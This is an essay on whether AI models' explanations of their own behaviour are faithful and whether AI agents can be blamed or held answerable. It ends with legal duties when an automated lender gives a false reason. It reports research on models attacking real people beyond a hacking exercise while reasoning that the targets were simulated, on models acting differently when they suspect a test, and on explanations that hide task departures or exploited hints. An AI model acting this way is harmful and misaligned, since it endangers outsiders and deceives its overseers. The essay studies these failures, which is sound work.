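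The models usually explained their behavior as complying with safety requirements, but after training on the inverted rules they usually explained it as serving their own interests. System prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, could suppress this pattern or bring it out in models that hadn't had the extra training.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's explanations of its behavior are worth auditing even if they are made up afterward, because they reveal the model's priorities and help trace harmful behavior to its training data. The experiment supports the claim about tracing more strongly than the claim about priorities, because the inverted training data was full of self-interested language, and a model can learn to talk that way without self-interest having much effect on what it does. The researchers could test this by varying what the model stands to lose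 in each dilemma and checking whether its choices change as well as its explanations.

Training also affects how much an explanation leaves out. In Young's study, two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0% for faithfulness, and size did little to predict scores overall. Chen and colleagues found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If graders check only the final answer, a model earns no reward for disclosing how it reached that answer.

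A model's explanation can look responsible while omitting that the model departed from its assigned task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined such departures. In its reasoning, GPT-4o typically discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. Claude openly weighed safety, but did so in place of the assigned task, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction could not tell. Such an explanation could hide the change of task even if every sentence in it were accurate.

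### Comparison with human confabulation

A model's false explanation can be as fluent and plausible as a person's. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) compared people and models more directly by adapting the switched-photograph experiment. Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written replies and then, on some trials, had to justify the one they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of the switches.

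Wu then had 15 models make similar choices and calmly told them that they had chosen the other reply. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the rest between 4.1% and 33%. The models accepted the switch far less often than people did, but they still had their original choices and reasons in front of them, while the people had only the switched reply. When Wu removed the earlier reasons and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected the switch almost perfectly, perhaps by comparing the replies again. A person with a written record of their choice would probably also do well, but that would not be evidence of insight into their own mind.

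False explanations may also have different causes in people and models. Keeling thinks human confabulation requires a wish to have good reasons, but Claude could produce its false account of how it adds numbers just by imitating human explanations. People can also start to act as their false accounts describe, but a model that begins each conversation afresh cannot do this unless developers train it on what it wrote or give it a record to consult.

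Researchers disagree about what "confabulation" means in models. Lindsey uses it for claims about internal states that have no basis in those states. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for factual errors that persist however one runs the model, which has nothing to do with self-explanation. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) claims that the parallel between models' factual inventions and the false memories of patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder, is formal, not metaphorical. But it pairs the patient's belief in the memory with the fluency and confidence of the model's output, and an actor can speak fluently and confidently without believing the lines.

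Belief matters because human confabulators are sincere. Anyone who thinks models have no beliefs must deny that they can confabulate in this sense, and also that they can lie. One way to avoid this dispute is to define confabulation by function. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, calls a model's explanation "grounded" if the mechanism it cites matches what can be measured, and makes no claim about inner experience. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, goes further by proposing a standard of "sound confabulation", under which people would judge a model's moral reasons by how well they justify the act and not by whether they caused it. Claude's schoolbook explanation of its addition would pass that test. Graham's letter would also pass if Nadia really had lacked experience, even if her sex had determined the decision.

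"Confabulation" is also a poor description of some unfaithful explanations, even if models have beliefs. On Jefferson's account, confabulators fill a gap because the correct explanation is not available to them. That could be true of Claude in the addition example, but not of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it is following the professor's hint and then gives the user an unrelated argument. In that case, the correct explanation was in the text a few lines earlier.

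## Whether an AI system can be blamed or asked to answer

People who misexplain a decision can still be to blame for it, so an unfaithful explanation doesn't rule out blaming an AI system either. Most of the views base blame on factors such as what the agent was aware of, which reasons it could respond to, or how much it cared about the people it affected, rather than on its explanation. It is uncertain whether an AI system has any awareness or concern.

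The most likely candidates for blame are AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Such an agent might make real choices without being responsible for them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and causally control the result, and suggests that great apes plausibly have it. Few people would think an ape deserves moral blame. The paper treats moral responsibility as a further question, and says only that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for it.

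### Facts that did not stop an attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, repeatedly gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model could access the internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to attack a software project's maintainer, a real person unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

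Fischer and Ravizza would test the process behind the attack by keeping it fixed and changing the reasons. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) came close to that in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They either let the model carry on in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

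With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would cause harm and fell outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

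The instruction stopped Mythos 5 in the other 22 runs, so it was able to hold back, which is enough for reactivity on Fischer and Ravizza's low standard. But it reacted to an order, and apparently not to the fact that it was about to harm a stranger. In this it resembles a dinner-party speaker who would have spared the friend only if the friend's publisher had been at the table.

The model's answers and its attacks came from separate runs. One copy started from the edited summary and answered the question, while another started from the same summary and attacked, having never admitted anything. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack. This weakens the argument that the answers show the model recognized the moral reason when it attacked. If it did recognize that reason, Fischer and Ravizza's claim that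 reactivity is "all of a piece" would imply that it could have acted on it, and people who admit that an act would hurt a stranger and do it anyway are among the easiest to blame.

The process that carries out a long task may therefore miss reasons that the model recognizes when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the training information to check this. Their results are good evidence that Mythos 5 could state moral reasons, but little evidence that those reasons could guide its work.

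Other incidents suggest that this insensitivity has limits. In an earlier assessment of four separate cases, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept attacking as signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, but stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. If responsibility comes in degrees, as Coates and Swenson propose, Opus 4.7 is the better candidate for blame, because a smaller change in its situation was enough to stop it.

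Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 varied, simulated exercises and recorded how often they tried to attack someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
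| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is weak evidence of respect for strangers, since its reasoning mostly cited obstacles to the attack. Anthropic's newer models look better, because they attacked rarely and usually cited harm or the limits of the task. But they were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. People with addictions who avoid drugs when a police officer is beside them are responding to a reason, namely the officer's presence, and the newer models may similarly have been responding to a suspected test.

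GPT-6 Astra's attacks are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have concluded that there was nobody to harm.

### Whether training can produce ill will or indifference

Nothing in these investigations suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was probably biased toward completing the task. In the separate incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It did find recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm, which we would call indifference in a person.

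One argument for attributing indifference to a model starts from what desires do. Semler points out that a popular account identifies a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not any feeling goes with it. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. If that is all a desire needs, training could give a model desires. The engineers' role in causing them would not matter much, because quality-of-will theorists judge people by the will they have, even though nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shaped it.

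An agent deserves blame for indifference only if it can care about others and fails to do so. A falling branch has no concern for the person underneath, but nobody resents it, because it cannot care. The best evidence that a model can care would therefore come from cases in which it does take a stranger's interests into account. Opus 4.7's sensitivity to authorization is some evidence, but a model could learn to respect authorization simply as a rule. A better test would keep the rules the same and change only how badly the stranger would suffer.

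Evidence of this kind is necessary because a model's account of its own motives is unreliable. Anthropic at first reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. If Mythos 5's stated belief had been what allowed it to attack, strong evidence against that belief should have made it stop sooner. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 its tool results one at a time, without the task history, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

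The direction of a model's mistakes can also help show whether they are honest. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had been honest, some would probably have favored the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

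A wife might use similar evidence to work out that her husband leaves her the housework because he dislikes it. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's pattern "motivated reasoning", but it establishes only a bias toward continuing. An agent that put its task ahead of a stranger's interests would show the same pattern as a system that had merely learned to write a justification before its next step. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that some of its statements did not match its internal state. It could not find a single root cause in training, though adding more training exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

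Researchers can watch a model make the same decision hundreds of times, which gives Doris more of a pattern to work with than any friend could observe. But Mythos 5 often condemned the attack when asked, so Doris would not count disregard for strangers as one of its values. The model might well defend finishing its work, and Doris could say that it weighed this ordinary value badly. He would still have to show that the model wants to finish its tasks for their own sake.

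### Awareness, feeling and moral understanding

An AI agent could be conscious of a fact in Levy's sense without feeling anything. In the edited runs, Mythos 5 had the facts about the maintainer in the text it was working from and brought them up when asked. But Levy also requires that such facts shape what the agent does, and they did not seem to shape the attack. Hatcher's requirement is hard to meet too, because the model often acknowledged the harm only when prompted. The original attack is even less clear, since the UK researchers quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) were unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

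Other philosophers think that feelings are essential. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, adapts a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but would never feel empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are in the same position:

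1. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain.
2. Something that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. Something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. Therefore, something that feels nothing cannot be morally responsible.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. The strain in the person's arms doesn't matter to the robot, so it is only part of an instruction and not a reason for the robot to help. Véliz admits nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says the same is true of rocks, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims algorithms are sentient.

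Part of this argument is out of date. Véliz wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models now change what they do in response to considerations stated in ordinary words, as Opus 4.7 did when it read that it lacked authorization. Véliz could reply that responding to a consideration is not the same as caring about it, which is plausible given that Mythos 5 could describe a harm and carry on regardless.

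Semler argues that moral agency does not require feeling, because an entity without experiences could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. For example, a traveler who believes that Switzerland is a country packs a passport for Zurich, but the belief need not feel like anything to her. Having a concept roughly means using it accurately and appropriately, perhaps with the flexibility to combine it with others in new ways. Semler claims only that moral agents without experiences are possible, not that any existing system is one. A model that applies the concept of harm when questioned but often ignores it when carrying out tasks might not meet even this standard for having the concept.

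Véliz's first premise seems too strong. Someone who had never felt pain could still learn that other people hate it, that it can ruin their lives, and that they have a claim not to suffer it. That is most of what a person needs to know to understand why hurting others is wrong. Feelings may matter more for accountability. Guilt is painful, and people who express resentment often want the wrongdoer to feel it. If a model feels nothing, people could still criticize its conduct, but punishing it would be pointless in a way that punishing a person is not. Its developers could retrain it or restrict what it can do, which is close to what Strawson meant by managing someone from the objective attitude.

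The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers what a machine might need, besides control and knowledge, to be morally responsible. Its example is a program that plays the video game Space Invaders. The program adjusts flexibly to pursue its goal and has information about which moves are available, so it may have some control and knowledge, but nobody would praise it for saving the Earth. The entry suggests four capacities it may lack: long-term projects based on things it cares about, a moral sense, consciousness in the sense of widely shared information, and control over its own aims.

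Current agents have made some progress on the first three. The runs in Anthropic's separate incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, although the agents were working on assigned projects. Models can discuss right and wrong fluently, though this does not always guide what they do. Artificial systems may also eventually share information internally better than people do, since human working memory holds only about seven items at a time.

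Control over one's aims is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about what it involves. If it only requires being able to criticize and revise one's aims, a model that abandons part of a task as harmful may have a little of this control, though its developers have far more control over its aims. Some accounts also require an agent to be the ultimate source of its own aims. People probably fail that requirement too, as the philosopher Galen Strawson has argued, so it would rule out blaming people as well as AI systems.

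### Justifying an act and standing behind it

The best case for calling an AI agent answerable comes from Hieronymi's idea that people are answerable for what they do by settling a question. An agent that considers whether a target is within its task, concludes that it is, and goes ahead seems to have settled such a question. It can also list the considerations it treated as settling the question, and a mistake in the list need not matter.

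A language model can easily produce a justification for a decision, and can usually produce one for the opposite decision as well. To stand behind a justification, a speaker also has to accept what follows from it, correct it if it turns out to be wrong, and let others hold them to it later. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models do this, arguing that their outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons" and that the randomness in how they select words does not amount to choice.

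Keshet's claim about reasons is open to dispute, because Opus 4.7 did behave differently when the considerations in front of it changed. The claim about commitments is more convincing. If someone tells a friend that honesty matters, the friend can remind them of it later, but a model often starts its next conversation with no record of what it said in the last one. In the UK AISI experiments, one copy could condemn an attack while another carried it out, and neither could answer for the other. Developers could give every copy a shared record of what the model had said. That would make it easier to hold the model to its words, but the model could then stay consistent with its earlier statements without being committed to them.

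Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot even give testimony. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something is an action for which the speaker takes responsibility. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
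3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. Therefore, machines cannot assert anything or give testimony.

Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, people can learn from it as they would from a measuring instrument, but they cannot ask it to defend what it said. Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like this. A model's explanation of its own decision would then be an instrument reading, neither honest nor dishonest, and the hint tests suggest that such readings are often unreliable.

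In another of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favorite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit them to. Mythos 5 is similar in one respect, because it often did not act in line with its statement that an attack would hurt a real person. Sparrow and Flenady wrote that ChatGPT could report that red things are colored but could not stop at a red light. AI agents can act on what they write, which weakens that contrast, but acting is not enough if their actions do not fit their words.

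The argument cannot show that machines are not responsible, because its third premise already assumes that they are not. Sparrow and Flenady defend the premise by arguing that holding someone responsible depends on being able to tell remorse from other reactions, such as irritation at the consequences. People do this partly by looking at faces and listening to voices, and machines lack the right kind of body. They acknowledge that this is controversial and say their main argument does not depend on it. One difficulty is that people accept written apologies from strangers they will never see, although they assume those strangers have faces.

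*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead treats accountability as a standing that people confer within their own practices, not a capacity that a system has or lacks. On this view, no experiment on a model could show that it was accountable. But people would still need grounds for conferring that standing, and the obvious grounds are the capacities already in dispute, such as the ability to respond to moral reasons and keep commitments.

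Sparrow and Flenady think a person can turn a machine's output into testimony by vouching for it. If a model writes Nadia's rejection letter and the firm sends it, the firm is now claiming that she lacks experience. Similarly, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) directs the demand for reasons at the person responsible for a system's agenda, and distinguishes that demand from blame. Someone who vouches for a machine need not understand all its workings, since a long record of reliable outputs may be enough. But a record of choosing good engineers would justify vouching only for the model's choices. To vouch for its explanations, the firm would need evidence that the reasons given in the letters are the ones that determined those choices.

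## Who answers when an AI system misexplains itself

A firm can vouch for its model's explanations in good faith and still send someone a false one. It may then plead that nobody knew what the model was doing. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a plea of this kind is sometimes correct:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could sufficiently control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
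2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Such harm falls into what Matthias called the responsibility gap. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for what happens while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but the system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

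One reply is that somebody chose to install an unpredictable machine. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024) notes the usual answer, which is that refusing to use such machines would mean losing their benefits, including improvements in safety. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without adequate warnings. This exception matters for false explanations because a developer may be unable to foresee which letter will give a false reason, but can learn from hint tests that many explanations leave out what changed the answer. Matthias rightly says that a low error rate is no guarantee against a particular error. But a known error rate is still a reason to take precautions, and a developer who ignores it is not blameless in the way the elevator's manufacturer was.

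### Opacity and vulnerability

In *Minds and Machines*, Vallor and Vierkant deny that a lack of knowledge and control sets AI apart from people. People also confabulate and act on influences they don't notice, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. If ignorance of one's own workings were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be a gap for much human conduct too.

Vallor and Vierkant draw on Vargas and McGeer, who justify blame partly on the grounds that it helps people become more responsible. Blame can do this even for someone who doesn't know why they hurt a friend, but only if the friend's reaction can affect them. Software cannot feel shame, and the people who build and run it are often cut off from those it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

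In one thought experiment, a clinician's mistaken diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. She honestly can't say why she made the mistake, but she must still answer for it, and her reputation and livelihood are at stake. In another version, the patient uploads test results and an autonomous system makes the mistake. A medical professional on a team with engineers and data scientists checks samples of the system's output. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer. But if a single medic had invented, built and deployed the system, she would clearly be answerable, even if she understood the mistake no better than the team did.

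Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the problem comes from dividing work among many people, as large corporations do. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) similarly argues that the responsibility gap reduces to this "problem of many hands" and the problem of collective agency.

The inventor's case is good evidence that opacity does not remove responsibility, but weaker evidence that vulnerability is important. She is exposed to the patient's anger, but she also took on the patient's care. Even if she were so rich, thick-skinned and close to retirement that nothing the patient said would affect her, she would still owe the patient an answer. Her role explains this better than her vulnerability does. Her vulnerability matters more to whether the patient's complaint will change anything.

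A clinician who can't explain her mistake can still hear the complaint, apologize and change how she works. If nobody behind an AI system does these things, our tolerance of human ignorance gives us no reason to tolerate the system's opacity. Saying "nobody knows why it did that" doesn't excuse the system's mistake, since the same answer wouldn't settle a complaint against the clinician.

A company that wants someone to answer for its system must give that person the power to investigate and correct the system's decisions, not just the job of hearing complaints. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers but can only repeat what an automated system has decided. The agent is exposed to the passengers' anger but did not cause the problem and cannot fix it.

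### Whether to demand more of algorithms than of people

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that regulators risk holding algorithms to a double standard. It criticizes a British House of Lords committee that opposed using AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the AI could fully explain them. Human officials don't meet that standard. They explain decisions by citing beliefs and goals, without describing what happened in their brains, and the reasons they cite may not be the real ones. A credit checker might favor a well-groomed applicant without realizing it.

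Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's decisions should normally need only the level of explanation we expect from people. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that driving less at night would have earned a lower premium. They also think the amount of transparency people demand should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine made the decision. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, if public agencies keep the human standard, they remain fully responsible for decisions they make with AI, and people can question them in ordinary language.

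One objection is that people risk dismissal or prison for their mistakes, while algorithms do not. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such incentives because their motives can lead them astray, whereas machines have no such motives. But this reply leaves out the companies behind the machines, which may profit from explanations that sound good and discourage complaints.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for explaining human and algorithmic decisions. They discuss Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people after a sensor malfunctioned and the automatic stability system, which relied heavily on that sensor, pushed the plane's nose down. To know what to fix, engineers need an explanation of the system's design, not just a statement that it "believed" the plane was climbing. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that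 people are more responsible for what an algorithm does because they can choose its design, whereas they can't choose a brain's. They also argue that some neural networks rely on combinations of features that match no ordinary concept. A plain-language reason can then only approximate what the network did, and it may be impossible to tell how closely.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and algorithms may be equally opaque but thinks human opacity is safer, because human prejudice will stay predictable while an algorithm may discriminate in new ways that are harder to find. This seems a good reason to check a new system more closely, though it would weaken if the system stayed the same for years and its errors became familiar.

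In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) denies that human and AI decision-making are always equally opaque. People often live up to the reasons they give, even false ones, which makes their later decisions easier to predict. A recruiter who wrongly says she rejected someone for lack of experience may start applying that standard consistently. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, participants who had defended a face they had not chosen went on to choose it.

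Many AI explanations come from a separate program that has no influence on the system it describes. Suppose a system that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the program attributes its predictions to age. This doesn't make the system rely on age, so the explanations will stay wrong until someone corrects them. Peters warns that such explanations can mislead people, who are used to other people trying to live up to the reasons they give.

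This difference may shrink if developers build models that consult their earlier explanations before deciding new cases. Self-regulation also doesn't help the candidate the recruiter has already rejected, who still has a false explanation for the decision. Peters relies partly on the fact that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, but this is weak evidence where nobody can see the pattern, as when each rejected applicant sees only her own letter.

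The best argument for demanding more of algorithms is that they are often easier to test, since a lender can rerun an application with one fact changed. Human weakness explains why we accept reasons from people that we can't check, but it doesn't justify accepting unchecked reasons from a model when checking is easy. This argument supports requiring tests more than it supports giving every applicant a description of the model's inner workings.

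### Owing an answer without being at fault

Bernard Williams gave the example of a blameless truck driver whose vehicle hits a child. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener treats the driver as a prime example of someone who owes others an answer without being at fault, and uses this idea to resolve a paradox about the case. Strict moral answerability resembles strict liability in law, which can require someone to pay compensation even if they weren't careless. A later book by Kiener (2025) extends the discussion to AI.

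Vallor and Vierkant take a similar view, drawing on Kiener and the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. In their example, someone borrows a friend's car and parks it safely, and a passing driver scrapes it. The borrower did nothing wrong but still owes the friend an account of what happened and help with the police report. In other cases, the right answer might be an apology, a remedy or a change in how one does things.

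Smith and Hieronymi tie answerability to a person's own judgments. The borrower made no judgment in favor of damaging the car, but is answerable because the friend entrusted the car to them. This answerability is more than an ordinary duty to help, because a stranger who saw the accident might also have a duty to help, yet the friend could not demand that the stranger account for the car.

Under strict answerability, a developer who offers a system's explanations as a reason to trust it must answer for them when they are false. Otherwise, the developer can cite an unfaithful explanation as evidence that the system decides well while people believe it, then say that nobody could have known once it turns out to be false. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers that used chains of thought and found that 21.7% made central claims or safety arguments that depended on the written reasoning reflecting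 what the model did. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35. These figures are estimates because an AI model classified the papers, but they suggest that many researchers rely on such explanations without enough checking.

### A false reason for refusing a loan

Maya applies for a loan to replace her delivery van. The lender's AI system rejects her, and Tom, a loan officer, signs a letter that gives low income as the reason. Maya takes on evening work and applies again six months later, but the system rejects her again. After she complains, the lender reruns her original application with different details. The system still rejects her when the lender doubles her income, but approves her at her original income when the lender marks an old debt as repaid. Maya had repaid that debt, and could have corrected the record within a week if the letter had mentioned it.

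The lender made the decision and sent the letter in its own name, so it owes Maya the true reason, an apology, a new decision and arguably something for the six months she lost. It owes her an answer even if it tested the system carefully. Whether it also deserves blame depends on how careful it was. It should also look for other applicants who received false reasons, since they have no way of knowing they should complain.

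American law already requires more than a plausible reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", with no exception for complex models. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so naming the unpaid debt could have been enough in Maya's case. The regulation excuses some inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. A lender that never checked its system's explanations would struggle to use that defense.

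In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Zerilli and colleagues observed in 2018 that the regulation's references to explanation were ambiguous. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who couldn't get a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. American and EU law therefore both favor the kind of plain explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but also require it to be true.

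The developer owes the lender the information it needs to give true reasons. The developer can test thousands of applications by changing the factor each explanation cites and seeing whether the decision changes. An unchanged decision doesn't prove the explanation false, because an applicant may have two problems that are each enough for a rejection, and fixing only one wouldn't change the result. If the explanations often fail the tests, the developer should warn lenders and stop presenting them as the system's reasons. A developer that never ran such tests can't use its ignorance as an excuse. If it knew about the problem and hid it, Maya can blame the developer directly as well as the lender.

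What Tom owes Maya depends on what he could do. If he only signs letters, he is in much the same position as the airline agent, but he can still admit that he doesn't know whether the reason is true and pass her complaint to someone who can reopen the case. He was careless to sign if he had the authority to review the decision and could see that her income was well above the lender's minimum. He may also confabulate. If Maya asks what went wrong, he might sincerely say that he looked at her income and had doubts, when he had only read the system's explanation. His answer would wrongly assure her that a person had checked the system's false reason.
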